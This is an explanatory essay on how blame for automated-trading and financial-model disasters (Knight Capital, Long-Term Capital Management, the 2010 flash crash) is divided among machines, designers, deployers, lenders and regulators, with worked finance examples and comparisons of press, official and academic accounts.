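# Who is blamed when automated systems and models cause disasters, and what the blame does to learning

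## What can be blamed when an automated system causes a disaster?

On 1 August 2012, order-routing software at Knight Capital, an American brokerage firm, sent millions of unintended orders to stock exchanges in about 45 minutes. The firm lost more than $460 million and merged with another trading company within a year.

Knight Capital's trading loss has at least four defensible explanations. Two anonymous people briefed on the matter traced it to a dormant program that started running again when Knight installed a new one, according to Gulf News' *Knight Group trading loss linked to old software*. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) that a technician had failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers. But the SEC charged the firm, for lacking controls that could have stopped the orders. Markets Media, a trade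 publication, called the chief executive, Thomas Joyce, "ultimately accountable".

After a disaster involving a trading program or a mathematical model, people can blame the system itself, those who wrote it, those who decided to use it, those who lent money because they trusted it, or those who made the rules for the market it ran in. A common hypothesis about these cases, which could be false, is that people blame the machine at first and its designers later.

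### Cause, blame and liability

The cause of a disaster is whatever produced the harm. Blame is a judgement that somebody was at fault, and liability is a legal duty to answer for the harm, usually by paying. They often fall on different parties.

Anglo-American courts start from the "but-for" test, which the philosopher Michael Moore sets out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*. Under this test, a defendant's act is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. Applied to Knight, the test identifies too many causes. The firm might well have avoided its loss if the technician had copied the code, if a second employee had checked the installation, or if somebody had retested the old program after a change in 2005. Courts therefore also require "proximate cause", which excludes harms that are too remote, too freakish or impossible to foresee. Lawyers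 dispute whether that is a question of fact or of policy. In Moore's example, a man stabs a woman who then dies because her religion forbids medical treatment. People can agree on the sequence of events and still disagree about whether he caused her death.

Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, adopt the philosopher Joel Feinberg's view that a person is to blame for a harm when their faulty action caused it. Knight's technician helped to cause the loss, but it is less clear how faulty the slip was, since Knight had no written procedure requiring anyone to check the work. Cooper and colleagues add that a society may also hold people accountable who did not directly cause the harm, because they are wealthy, can explain what happened, or head the organisation. Joyce's position fits that description.

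A company can be liable without being at fault. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive makes companies strictly liable for damage from defective products, whether or not they were careless, as the law firm Taylor Wessing explains in *New product liability risks for AI products*. The directive covers standalone software and AI systems that reach the EU market after 9 December 2026, according to the legal blog Product Law Perspective (2026). Legal terms that sound like blame may also imply little of it. The SEC found that Knight "willfully" broke its rules, but explained in a footnote that the word means only that the firm knew what it was doing, not necessarily that it knew it was breaking a rule.

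A California law, AB 316, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from claiming in their defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Its text, reproduced in the legislation database ETO AGORA, still allows defendants to present evidence about causation, what they could have foreseen, and the fault of others.

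### The possible targets

Accounts of automated disasters distribute blame among roughly these candidates:

- The machine or model itself. Popper (2012), in *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million*, put the loss down to a "computer glitch" and tied it to the spread of computerized trading.
- The operator, meaning the person who runs or watches the system while it works. Before the market opened, Knight's staff received 97 automated emails that mentioned the error, and nobody acted on them. Knight had not designed those emails as alerts.
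- The designer, meaning whoever chose the system's objective, rules, code or assumptions.
- The deployer, meaning the firm or manager that put the system to use and set its limits. The SEC's case against Knight is mostly a case against a deployer.
- Lenders and regulators, who finance the activity or supervise it. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the federal panel that investigated the crisis of 2008, concluded that the Federal Reserve could have stopped the flow of toxic mortgages by setting lending standards, and did not.
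- The structure of the market. The journalist Stephen Gandel, in Fortune's *Why Knight lost $440 million in 45 minutes* (2012), blamed the contest between exchanges and brokers for small investors' orders, and called for regulators to step in.

"Designer" is the hardest of these labels to assign. Suppose one person derives a formula for a portfolio's risk that assumes calm markets, a programmer translates it faithfully into code, and a manager uses the output to set a very high limit on the firm's position. The first two are both designers, one of the assumptions and one of the code. The manager is a deployer because they set the limit, though a newspaper might call all three "the people behind the algorithm". In a small firm, one person may do all three jobs.

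Designers also lose control of what they make. In *Quants, Models, and the Blame Game* (mathbabe, 2012), the mathematician Cathy O'Neil wrote that as soon as a quant, a specialist who builds financial models, produces something useful, more powerful people in the bank take it over. She left open who is responsible for the risk if the quant warned that the model was only a sketch and the bank bet everything on it anyway. She added that quants make "easy fall guys" because they admit their models are crude.

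The choices that lead to a disaster can also be made years apart. Knight's old program originally counted the shares it had already traded and stopped when an order was full. Somebody moved that counter in 2005, seven years before the loss, and nobody retested the program. *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure*, by the finance scholar J. R. Varma on jrvarma.in, lists three failures: leaving unused code in place in 2003, skipping the tests in 2005, and omitting a second check of the technician's work in 2012. Varma thought skipping the tests was the worst of these and omitting the second check perhaps the least serious. Whoever wrote the original code is not on the list. Cooper and colleagues call this spread of work across people the problem of "many hands", and it means that anyone who says designers were blamed has to name the choice as well as the person.

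### Four kinds of account

Where blame lands depends partly on who is writing, and with what evidence.

Press coverage is good evidence of whom people blamed at the time but much weaker evidence of the cause, because journalists write within hours and cannot inspect the code. They rely on company statements, market prices and interviews. Rexrode (2012), in *Cost of glitch for Knight Capital*, reported blame for both the software and the staff, quoting Joyce's remark that "You cannot keep people from doing stupid things" alongside Knight's explanation that new trading software had triggered the problem. Early coverage of Knight was unreliable about the mechanism. Gandel guessed that the firm had been trying to get around a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange, but the SEC later found that Knight had changed its software so that customers could take part in it. The anonymous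 sources said the old program multiplied trades by a thousand, when in fact it could no longer detect that an order was full and kept sending more.

An official inquiry exists to establish what happened. Its members can spend months gathering documents and testimony, and they can criticise people who broke no rule, including the regulators. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission described its first task as finding out what happened, how and why, and it also set out to identify responsibility. It attributed the crisis to "human action and inaction", not to "computer models gone haywire". Some inquiries deliberately avoid assigning responsibility. Under a regulation reproduced in FindLaw's *Nature of investigation*, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air crashes, does not conduct investigations to determine anyone's "rights, liabilities, or blame". The members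 of such a broad inquiry as the commission's may disagree, and its majority report came out with two dissenting reports from its Republican minority, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Financial crisis panel finds many at fault*.

An enforcement case has a narrower purpose, to sanction a party for breaking a rule. The agency can obtain internal records that no journalist will see, but it looks only for violations by parties under its authority. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty against Knight, which settled without admitting or denying the findings. In Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), the engineer John Allspaw objected to reading the SEC's order as a post-mortem, the engineers' term for a review of a failure. He argued that the order sets out what Knight failed to do but leaves out why its engineers' decisions made sense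 to them at the time. He also pointed out that electronic trading had no independent investigator comparable to the NTSB. His objection is fair about motives and working conditions, but it understates the order's value as a technical source, because the dates and code changes in it allowed Varma to separate one failure from another.

Academic researchers are the last to investigate, often by years, and want to explain a pattern more than a single event. They interview practitioners, compare cases and test general claims, but they cannot compel evidence. In *Who is in Control of Markets*, Svetlova summarised case studies of investors at work and concluded that financial models do not dictate decisions. Fund managers often start with a model's valuation and then apply their own judgement. Such research can challenge the premise of a press story, such as the belief that bankers blindly obeyed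 a formula. But it relies heavily on what practitioners say and show, and after 2008 few of them had any reason to say they had been fooled.

### Some finance

The cases involve a few financial ideas. Leverage is the ratio of a fund's assets to its own capital. A fund that has $1 million and borrows $19 million to buy $20 million of bonds has leverage of 20, and a 5 percent fall in the bonds wipes out its capital. The term of the loans also matters. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that much of the large investment banks' borrowing before 2008 was overnight, so they had to renew it every day. Lenders who lose confidence can then ruin a firm quickly by refusing to renew its loans.

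A short sale is a bet that a price will fall. The seller borrows shares, sells them, and hopes to buy them back for less before returning them. If the price rises, the seller's potential loss is unlimited. A futures contract commits two parties to trade something, such as oil or the value of a share index, at a later date and at a price they fix today. Traders put down only a small deposit, so futures also involve leverage. An investor who owns many shares can sell index futures to protect against a fall in the market.

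An exchange's order book is its running list of offers to buy and sell, arranged by price. If the best offers to buy a stock are for 100 shares at $10.00, 100 at $9.90 and 100 at $9.50, someone who must sell 300 shares at once takes all three, and the last trade happens 5 percent below the first. If there were offers to buy thousands of shares near $10.00, the same sale would barely move the price. This capacity to absorb trades is called liquidity, and it can disappear in seconds because traders are free to withdraw their offers.

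Value-at-risk is an estimate of the loss that a portfolio will not exceed, with a stated probability, over a stated period. If a bank's one-day value-at-risk at 99 percent is $10 million, the estimated chance of losing more than that tomorrow is 1 in 100, which amounts to two to three trading days a year. The figure doesn't show how much more the bank could lose, so its worst day could bring a loss of $11 million or $1 billion. The estimate can also be wrong because of poor data or assumptions. This is one source of model risk, the risk of loss from a model that is wrong or that people use wrongly.

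### Defects and dynamic failures

A navigation app with a bug that discards road-closure notices might direct a driver to a closed bridge. The bug is a defect, a fault that makes a part do something its makers did not intend, and fixing it solves the problem.

The same app can cause harm even without the bug. If a crash blocks the motorway and the quickest way round for each of ten thousand drivers is the same village street, the app sends them all there and the street jams. Each route was the best available when the app computed it, but giving everyone the same route caused the harm. This is a dynamic failure, meaning harm that arises from optimization itself, or from several optimizers interacting, while each part works as written. An optimizer here is any procedure, program or trained system that searches for whatever scores best on a set objective, in this case a short journey. The app's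 advice also changes the traffic, which becomes the app's next input, creating what engineers call a feedback loop.

A computer executes faulty code as literally as sound code, so "as written" has to mean as people intended the code to work. Knight's router followed its instructions exactly, but nobody at Knight wanted a router that could not tell when an order was full, and the SEC rightly called the old code defective. One event can also involve both kinds of failure. According to Fortune, other firms' computers detected the burst of activity from Knight and traded on it, presumably as their owners intended.

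When a defect causes a disaster, investigators can ask who introduced the faulty part and who should have caught it. The jammed village had no faulty part, so they have to look instead at whoever chose the objective or let everybody follow the same advice. The idea that blame ends with designers is most plausible here, but it still has to be checked against the cases. A series of accounts of one event would support it if the early ones faulted the machine and the later ones faulted the people who chose its objective, rules, code or assumptions. Two official findings fit the idea badly. The SEC faulted Knight mainly for missing controls, and the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission spread the fault across executives and regulators. The order of publication can also make blame appear to move from machine to human even if nobody has changed their mind. Journalists write first and repeat what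 companies tell them about glitches, while regulators arrive later and can sanction a person or a firm but never a program.

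## Who was blamed for the near-collapse of Long-Term Capital Management?

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was a hedge fund, a lightly regulated investment partnership for institutions and rich individuals, that nearly went bankrupt in September 1998. John Meriwether, a former star bond trader at the investment bank Salomon Brothers, ran it from Greenwich, Connecticut. His partners included Robert C. Merton and Myron Scholes, who won the 1997 Nobel Prize in economics for their work on pricing options, and David Mullins, a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve. Fourteen banks and securities firms put in $3.6 billion and took control to prevent a disorderly failure.

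After interviewing the fund's partners and several of their competitors, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie (2006), in *Arbitrage*, a chapter of his book *An Engine, Not a Camera*, compared five explanations:

- The partners were greedy and gambled recklessly. Popular commentators held this view.
- The partners had blind faith in mathematical models. This was also a popular view.
- The fund borrowed too much. Better-informed commentators preferred this explanation, including the federal officials who reported on the case in 1999.
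- Russia's default in August 1998 set off a "flight to quality", a rush into assets that were safer and easier to sell. This was the most common explanation of the price movements that hurt the fund.
- Other traders had copied LTCM, so that many firms held overlapping positions and drove prices against one another when they sold. This was MacKenzie's own hypothesis.

Greed and blind faith are the partners' faults. They share the blame for excessive borrowing with their lenders, but no one at the fund could control the panic over Russia. Copying is the hardest of the five explanations to blame on anyone, because each copier was making an ordinary trade.

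### How the fund lost its money

LTCM looked for pairs of similar assets whose prices had drifted apart. It bought the cheaper one, sold the more expensive one short, and waited for the prices to converge. Royal Dutch and Shell were a well-known pair. The two companies split the income of a single oil group in a fixed 60 to 40 ratio under a 1907 agreement, but in 1997 Royal Dutch shares cost about 8 percent more than that ratio implied. LTCM bought Shell and sold Royal Dutch short. A fall in the oil price would hurt both companies about equally, so the fund was betting only on the gap.

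These gaps are usually tiny, so a trader needs leverage to make much money from them. Many of LTCM's trades involved swaps, contracts in which two parties exchange fixed interest payments for floating ones. MacKenzie describes a $5 billion position on the difference between swap rates and government bond yields, for which LTCM needed only $100 million to $125 million of its own money. The trade earned $35 million, a return of 28 to 35 percent on that money, in eight months or less.

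The fund earned its investors about 40 percent after fees in both 1995 and 1996, and a little under 20 percent in 1997. At the end of 1997, the managers gave $2.7 billion back to investors, which left the fund with $4.8 billion of capital, but they apparently kept its positions as large as before. These figures come from the President's Working Group on Financial Markets' *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), a report by the heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). At the end of August 1998, the fund held over $125 billion in assets, more than 25 times its capital at the start of the year.

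On 17 August 1998 Russia defaulted on its rouble bonds and devalued the currency. LTCM had little money in Russia, but it typically owned the riskier or less tradable asset of each pair and had sold the safer one short, so it lost on both sides when investors moved to safer assets. It lost $550 million on 21 August and $1.8 billion over the whole month, or 44 percent of its capital. The Royal Dutch premium, which LTCM had bet would shrink, at times exceeded 17 percent.

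The fund might have survived its August losses. On 2 September Meriwether faxed its investors an estimate of the loss and invited them to invest more, since the price gaps were unusually wide. Merton recalled that the letter was on the Internet five minutes later. LTCM's counterparties, the firms on the other side of its trades, began to fear that it would default. Each day they and LTCM valued their contracts, and the side that had lost money gave the other collateral. Because hardly anyone was trading, many prices were plausible, and counterparties chose the ones that entitled them to the most collateral. This cost LTCM about $1 billion on stock-index options in September.

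On 23 September the fourteen firms agreed to take a 90 percent stake. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York hosted the talks but spent no public money. The partners and original investors kept about $400 million, a tenth of what their holdings had recently been worth.

### The laureates and their models

The press began assigning blame before the rescue. BusinessWeek's *Failed Wizards of Wall Street* (1998), dated 21 September, attributed the losses to computer models that failed when markets dried up and familiar patterns broke down. In December, Viles's *1998: LTCM collapses* (1998) described on CNNfn a supposedly foolproof strategy "cooked up by Nobel Prize-winning economists". Times Higher Education's *A $4.5bn hole in the hedge* said that the theories of Merton and Scholes failed in the summer of 1998.

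Books and television kept the laureates at the centre of the story. A reviewer for the Minneapolis Fed retold Roger Lowenstein's book *When Genius Failed* as a fable about sorcerers, with Merton and Scholes as "wizard high priests". In a 2000 essay for the London Review of Books, MacKenzie complained that some of the commentary was pure Schadenfreude and that a BBC *Horizon* programme about the two men had distorted the story.

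LTCM is a poor example of blame moving from a machine to its designers, because blaming the models was already a way of blaming Merton and Scholes. BusinessWeek mocked the "wizards" in its headline and faulted their models in the same article.

There is little evidence that the partners gambled recklessly. They had told investors to expect the fund's value to fluctuate by about 20 percent a year, and before the crisis it fluctuated by only 11 percent. MacKenzie had difficulty finding anyone, inside or outside the fund, who could be proved to have called it reckless before it got into trouble. The Working Group made the milder point that the managers had a reason to increase leverage because they wanted to maximise returns and management fees on each dollar of capital. That incentive is ordinary in finance and is little evidence of bad character.

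The partners did not have blind faith in their models either. Nobody needed advanced mathematics to see that Royal Dutch was expensive relative to Shell. Eric Rosenfeld, a partner whose doctorate Merton had supervised, had priced bond options at Salomon with much simpler models than he had used as an academic. Merton warned his students on the day of the Nobel announcement that measuring a risk does not eliminate it, according to a passage of Lowenstein's book quoted in Harvard Magazine's *Risk without Reward* (2001).

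The partners also tested their portfolio against disasters too rare for the statistics to capture, including a stock-market crash and the failure of European monetary union. They bought what amounted to insurance against a default by Italy. In their main risk model, they deliberately replaced observed figures with worse ones. For example, dollar swap spreads had typically varied by 0.12 percentage points a year, but the partners assumed 0.15.

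Their most important safety margin concerned correlation, a measure of how closely two things move together. It is 0 for unrelated positions and 1 for positions that move in lockstep. In five years of data, LTCM had found correlations of 0.1 or less between its positions, and Meriwether told MacKenzie that the fund used around 0.3 in its analyses. Another partner, Richard Leahy, said that correlations jumped to about 0.7 during the crisis.

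A simplified portfolio shows how much this matters. Suppose a fund divides its money equally among 20 positions. Each has the same risk, *s*, measured as the standard deviation of its returns, and each pair has the same correlation, *r*. The portfolio's variance, which is the square of its risk, adds up 20 terms for the single positions and 20 × 19 = 380 terms for the pairs. Each position has a weight of 1/20, so each term has a weight of 1/400:

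variance = (20*s*² + 380*rs*²) / 400 = *s*² × (1 + 19*r*) / 20

The square root gives the portfolio's risk, *s* × sqrt((1 + 19*r*)/20).

| Correlation | Portfolio risk | LTCM's experience |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.38*s* | Top of the usual range before 1998 |
| 0.3 | 0.58*s* | Assumed, as a safety margin |
| 0.7 | 0.85*s* | Approximate level in the crisis |

Diversification removes more than 60 percent of the risk of a single position at the observed correlation, but only 15 percent in the crisis. The safety margin covered less than half of this increase in risk. Adding more positions would hardly have helped, because at a correlation of 0.7 even an unlimited number of them carries a risk of 0.84*s*.

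Higher correlation between the fund's positions can't account for the whole loss. A fluctuation of 11 percent a year is roughly 3 percent a month. Raising the correlation from 0.1 to 0.7 increases that to about 7 percent, and the smaller capital base of 1998 might have increased it to 11 percent. The fund lost four times as much in August, so individual positions must also have moved much further than before.

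The economist Philippe Jorion estimated the fund's risks from public information. Jorion (2000), in *Risk management lessons from Long‐Term Capital Management*, concluded that LTCM had severely underestimated its risk by relying on a short history and concentrating its bets. He also objected that it used the same covariance matrix, a table of how widely each position varies and how the positions vary together, to choose positions and to measure their risk. Any such table contains errors. An optimizer that uses it to find safe and profitable combinations will tend to select those whose risk the table understates, and checking the result against the same table can't reveal the mistake.

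MacKenzie's defence of the partners doesn't refute Jorion's criticism. MacKenzie relied heavily on interviews with men whose reputations were at stake, though the safety margins they described are specific and plausible. The partners did distrust their numbers, but far too little. The Working Group likewise found that LTCM's models underestimated both its risk and the effect of its own positions on markets. These criticisms apply to a risk model and the people who set its assumptions. They don't show that the theory of option pricing was wrong, and much of the fund's reasoning about prices held up. For example, the Royal Dutch premium did vanish in the spring of 2001, though too late for LTCM to profit from it.

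### Lenders and supervisors

The two federal reports of 1999 focused less on the partners' brilliance than on how the fund had been able to borrow so much. The Working Group saw constraining excessive leverage as the central policy issue. Credit should become more expensive or harder to get as a firm takes more risk, but LTCM's creditors, investors and counterparties had provided no effective check on its overall activities. The General Accounting Office, the audit agency of Congress, was blunter in October. Its report, *Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), concluded that the fund had grown dangerously large primarily because the banks and securities firms that dealt with it failed to enforce their own standards.

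MacKenzie thought the leverage explanation almost true by definition, and compared it to blaming a plane crash on the plane having left the ground. Convergence trading doesn't pay without borrowed money. LTCM's leverage ratio of 28 to 1 at the end of 1997 was also not unusual on Wall Street. GAO put Goldman Sachs at 34 to 1 in 1998, Merrill Lynch at 30 to 1 and Lehman Brothers at 28 to 1.

The comparison with investment banks slightly understates the fund's risk. The SEC told GAO that the banks' assets were less volatile. The Working Group noted that banks had more varied sources of income and funding, and thought LTCM's exposure to certain market risks was probably several times that of a major dealer's trading portfolio.

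The managers had also chosen to return that $2.7 billion. If they had kept it, and nothing else had changed, the August loss would have taken about a quarter of the fund's capital instead of 44 percent. Even after September's losses, the fund would have had roughly $3 billion left, and the panic among its counterparties might never have started. By the but-for test, there is a good case that returning the money was a cause of the near-failure. The managers made that decision as deployers, using their own judgment rather than a formula.

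The lenders were lax partly because business with LTCM was profitable and banks were competing for it after years of good economic conditions. They took collateral for what the fund already owed them, but generally not for what it might owe if prices moved before they could close out their trades. LTCM often obtained contracts with no initial margin, the deposit that normally protects a lender against such moves. The balance sheets it gave its counterparties did not show where its risks were concentrated, and most firms accepted that.

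GAO reported that regulators saw a "halo" effect, in which creditors relied on the partners' credentials in place of ordinary credit analysis. The Nobel Prizes therefore helped to persuade lenders not to check, which is a different role from the one the newspapers gave them. Some firms refused to relax their standards for LTCM, which makes it harder to excuse those that did. According to the fund's officials, the firms that refused stayed away because they expected it to disclose too little about its strategies.

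Supervisors had missed the problem too. The Federal Reserve surveyed large banks about their hedge-fund business in late 1997 and early 1998, relied on the banks' answers, and concluded that their controls were adequate. The CFTC received LTCM's accounts for 1997, which showed leverage of about 28 to 1 and derivatives with a face value above $1 trillion. Its staff were only supposed to look for compliance problems, and they found none when they reviewed the accounts along with more than 1,000 other statements. The SEC could not see much of the business that securities firms did through unregulated affiliates. Days before officials visited LTCM in September, the Federal Reserve's chairman, Alan Greenspan, testified that hedge funds were "strongly regulated by those who lend the money".

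GAO was freer than the Working Group to dwell on these failures, because the Working Group's members ran the agencies concerned. GAO pointed out that the Working Group had not recommended ways to improve how those agencies coordinated their oversight. Neither body was trying to punish anyone. The CFTC separately investigated two futures brokers that had dealt with LTCM and found no violations.

The officials spread the responsibility much more widely than the press, whose readers could conclude that two professors had been too clever. The officials also explained better how the fund became so large. They didn't clear its managers, and they agreed with journalists that the models had failed, but they found similar weaknesses at the firms that lent to LTCM and were supposed to keep it in check. A reader of their reports would therefore worry about the next large borrower.

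### The copied trades

Leverage explains why LTCM was vulnerable but not why such different investments lost money together. Russia's default had no obvious connection with the relative price of two oil companies' shares. The flight to quality partly explains the losses, because it hurt anyone who owned the less safe asset of a pair. MacKenzie accepted that this flight happened but argued that copying had made it much worse.

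Traders elsewhere had heard how much LTCM earned. Meriwether recalled that their bosses asked why they couldn't make $2 billion a year too. A new fund, Convergence Asset Management, raised $700 million in January 1998 from investors whom LTCM had turned away. LTCM tried to hide its trades, but competitors worked out many of them and found others independently. The firms' overlapping positions formed what MacKenzie called a "superportfolio", which no single firm owned or could see in full.

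The selling began before Russia's default. In July 1998 Salomon's new owner closed the bank's American arbitrage desk, which was losing money. Another desk, which was not accountable for the resulting losses, quickly sold the closed desk's positions. Costas Kaplanis, Salomon's head of global arbitrage, said this selling also hurt every other fund with the same trades. After the default, a large British bank abandoned its bets on sterling swap spreads because its managers disliked the losses, which increased losses at Salomon and LTCM. Traders at some hedge funds expected their investors to withdraw if losses reached about 15 percent, so they sold positions they still believed in.

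MacKenzie tried to separate copying from a general flight to quality by looking for cases in which the two should have moved prices differently, such as swap spreads. In a panic, investors prefer government bonds to contracts with banks, so swap spreads should widen everywhere. But if arbitrageurs were abandoning their bets, the spreads should widen most where they had bet on narrowing, and less or not at all where they had bet on widening.

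| Country | LTCM's bet on the swap spread | Increase, June–July to September 1998 (hundredths of a percentage point) |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Narrowing | 40 |
| United States | Narrowing | 23 |
| Japan | Neutral overall | 7 |
| France | Widening | 6 |

Option prices followed a similar pattern. LTCM had sold five-year options on the main American, British, French, German and Swiss share indices, but not on Japan's Nikkei. Implied volatility, roughly the size of the swings that option buyers were paying to insure against, rose by 7.1 to 9.5 percentage points in those five markets and by 4.7 points in Japan. MacKenzie had data on nine of LTCM's thirteen major positions, and all nine moved as his hypothesis predicted. Five of these movements were inconsistent with a simple flight to quality, and the other four may have been.

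This is the best evidence for the superportfolio, but it has weaknesses. The data came from JWM Partners, the firm Meriwether founded after LTCM. Nobody knows exactly what the copiers held, so MacKenzie used LTCM's own portfolio as a stand-in. By September, traders were also avoiding anything they thought LTCM might have to sell. On the day of Meriwether's fax, the price of bonds that pay out according to hurricane damage fell 20 percent, although hurricanes had not become more likely. MacKenzie acknowledged that a run on LTCM and a collapse of the superportfolio would produce the same price patterns. His figures are strong evidence that particular positions mattered, but weaker evidence that copying was the reason.

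The attacks of 11 September 2001 also sent investors into safe assets, yet no major hedge fund failed, and JWM Partners roughly broke even that month. MacKenzie's interviewees guessed that other firms had perhaps a tenth as much capital in such trades as in 1998. This fits his hypothesis, but JWM was also less leveraged than LTCM had been, which could also explain its result.

Some critics blamed risk management for the selling. In his 2000 essay, MacKenzie argued that banks' value-at-risk limits had forced their traders to sell into a falling market. Jorion, in *Fallacies about the effects of market risk management systems* (2002), disputed one version of this argument, that international capital rules had forced banks to sell. Under those rules, a bank had to hold capital equal to the higher of its latest value-at-risk and at least three times its average value-at-risk over the past 60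 trading days. The figure based on the average was almost always higher, and it changed slowly. Jorion calculated that the requirement for a fixed holding of American shares would have peaked only at the end of November, when the crisis was over. Banks also held much more capital than the rules required.

Jorion doubted that banks had been crowding into the same trades. The daily trading results of six American commercial banks had an average correlation of only 0.12 between January 1998 and March 2000. In *Bank Trading Risk and Systemic Risk* (2005), he again found low correlations between banks' trading revenues.

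Jorion's argument that the capital rules were not to blame is convincing, and MacKenzie wrote more cautiously about them in 2006. But it doesn't refute the superportfolio explanation. As Jorion pointed out, the rules did not apply to investment banks or hedge funds, which were the main copiers in MacKenzie's account. Banks could also set their own limits for traders, and one trader told MacKenzie that managers had enforced these limits mechanically. A low correlation over 27 months also doesn't rule out a few weeks of moving together. LTCM's own positions had a correlation of 0.1 or less for years before August 1998.

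MacKenzie attributes the disaster largely to the combined effect of actions that were each reasonable. The pricing logic of the trades was sound, managers who cut their losses were doing their jobs, and counterparties who demanded collateral were protecting their shareholders. The Working Group recognized part of this when it observed that no firm has an incentive to limit its own risks for the sake of others. But LTCM's risk model failed at the task it was built for, and the firm's managers and lenders made avoidable mistakes.

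### After the rescue

The 1999 reports affected lenders most. Bank regulators told their examiners to look more closely at how banks assessed large trading customers, and twelve major banks and securities firms formed a group to write better standards. Surveys by the accounting firm Arthur Andersen found that lenders had tightened credit terms and reduced their exposure to hedge funds. But the Working Group had already noticed in April 1999, seven months after the rescue, that some lenders were relaxing their terms again.

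It recommended that hedge funds publish more about their risks, though not their strategies or positions. It did not propose direct limits on the funds' leverage, but it did recommend that Congress let regulators collect detailed information from the unregulated affiliates of securities firms. GAO thought this power insufficient, because regulators would still be unable to set capital standards for those affiliates or punish them. Even with better disclosure by each fund, the public would have learned little about how much different funds' positions overlapped.

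Crowded trades returned after LTCM. In August 2007, several funds that traded shares by computer lost heavily on similar holdings. Before the market turmoil of March 2020, some hedge funds had been buying US Treasury bonds, almost entirely with borrowed money, and selling futures on them to profit from a small difference in price known as the basis. When the pandemic sent investors rushing for cash, these funds sold Treasuries, as did foreign central banks and mutual funds. Treasury prices fell, although investors seeking safety in a crisis normally push them up. Economists disagree about how much the hedge funds contributed. The Federal Reserve calmed the market by buying hundreds of billions of dollars of Treasuries within weeks, whereas the rescue of LTCM had used only private money. Central banks were still warning about the basis trade in 2025 and 2026. Lenders often finance it with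 little or no margin, on terms much like those LTCM had obtained.

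## Who was blamed for the flash crash of May 2010?

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, lost about 1,000 points in less than five minutes and regained most of them in the next fifteen. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 p.m. to one cent at 2:49, then were back at $39.51 by 2:50. Nearly $1 trillion of market value vanished and came back, according to UC Santa Cruz (2016), and no economic news explained it.

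In the five years after the crash, people blamed a typing error, high-speed trading firms, a mutual fund company in Kansas, and a man who traded from his home in west London. WatersTechnology's *(Still) Deconstructing the Flash Crash* (2016) still included all of these suspects, and its author admitted that nobody knew exactly what had happened. The blame started with a supposed human error and largely missed the bank that supplied the program at the centre of the official account, so it did not pass from a machine to its designer.

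### A typing error and six hypotheses

Within hours of the crash, CNBC reported that a trader might have made a "fat finger" error, typing "billion" instead of "million" in an order to sell shares in Procter & Gamble, whose price had briefly fallen by more than a third. The strange prices made this a reasonable guess, but nobody ever found such an order.

Twelve days after the crash, in the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), staff at the two regulators reported no evidence of a fat-finger error, computer hacking or terrorism, though they could not completely rule these out. They were working on six other ideas:

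- Falling prices for index products may have set off selling in individual shares. These products include exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a single share, and the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index worth about $55,000 at the time.
- Buyers may have become scarce because electronic market makers, firms that continually offer to buy and sell, withdrew.
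- Exchanges had different rules, so trading in a share could slow down on one exchange while it continued on others.
- Some market makers had posted "stub quotes", placeholder offers at absurd prices such as one cent, which met a formal duty to quote a price but which they never expected anyone to accept.
- Investors had left stop-loss orders, instructions to sell automatically if a price fell to a certain level, and these may have set off one another.
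- Exchange-traded funds had suffered more than other securities, for reasons the staff did not yet understand.

The staff named no culprit in these hypotheses, but they also mentioned one account that sold E-minis and bought none from about 2:32 to 2:51, making up about 9 percent of trading in that time. They noted that the same trader and others had carried out hedges of similar size before.

### The fund's sell program

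That account had the leading role in the final report, which the agencies published on 1 October 2010. In a joint statement from the SEC (2010), the two agencies' chairs said that the report "identifies what happened". The economists Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, quote its reconstruction at length. The main steps were these:

1. Worries about European government debt had already made prices volatile and buyers scarce. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. The program aimed to sell 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time".
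2. High-speed firms and other short-term traders bought many of these contracts. So did arbitrageurs, who bought E-minis and sold the matching shares or index funds. Their trades spread the selling from the futures market in Chicago to the stock market.
3. The high-speed firms never held many contracts for long, so they soon began to sell, often to one another. In one stretch of 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The staff called this "hot potato" trading. It increased the volume, and the program's target rose with it.
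4. Buyers withdrew. By 2:45:28, the E-mini order book contained offers to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the number at the start of the day.
5. At that moment an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trades for five seconds, to prevent a cascade of stop-loss orders. Traders could still enter, change and cancel orders during the pause. The price stabilised when trading resumed, and then rose.
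6. Many individual shares kept falling. Some market makers had paused their systems, so a seller might find only stub quotes. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities at prices at least 60 percent away from those at 2:40. The exchanges later cancelled them.

Journalists read the report in opposite ways on the day it appeared. The Economist's *What caused the flash crash?* (2010) summed it up as "One big, bad trade", while MarketWatch's headline was *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). Both readings are fair, because a person decided to sell and used a program that set the pace of the sales.

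The press soon identified the seller as Waddell & Reed, a Kansas fund manager. According to the official report, the company had taken more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts in an earlier program, when its traders considered price and time as well as volume. In May 2010 it sold the same number in about 20 minutes. The company, as the deployer, had chosen to follow volume alone, and regulators criticized that choice more than any flaw in the code.

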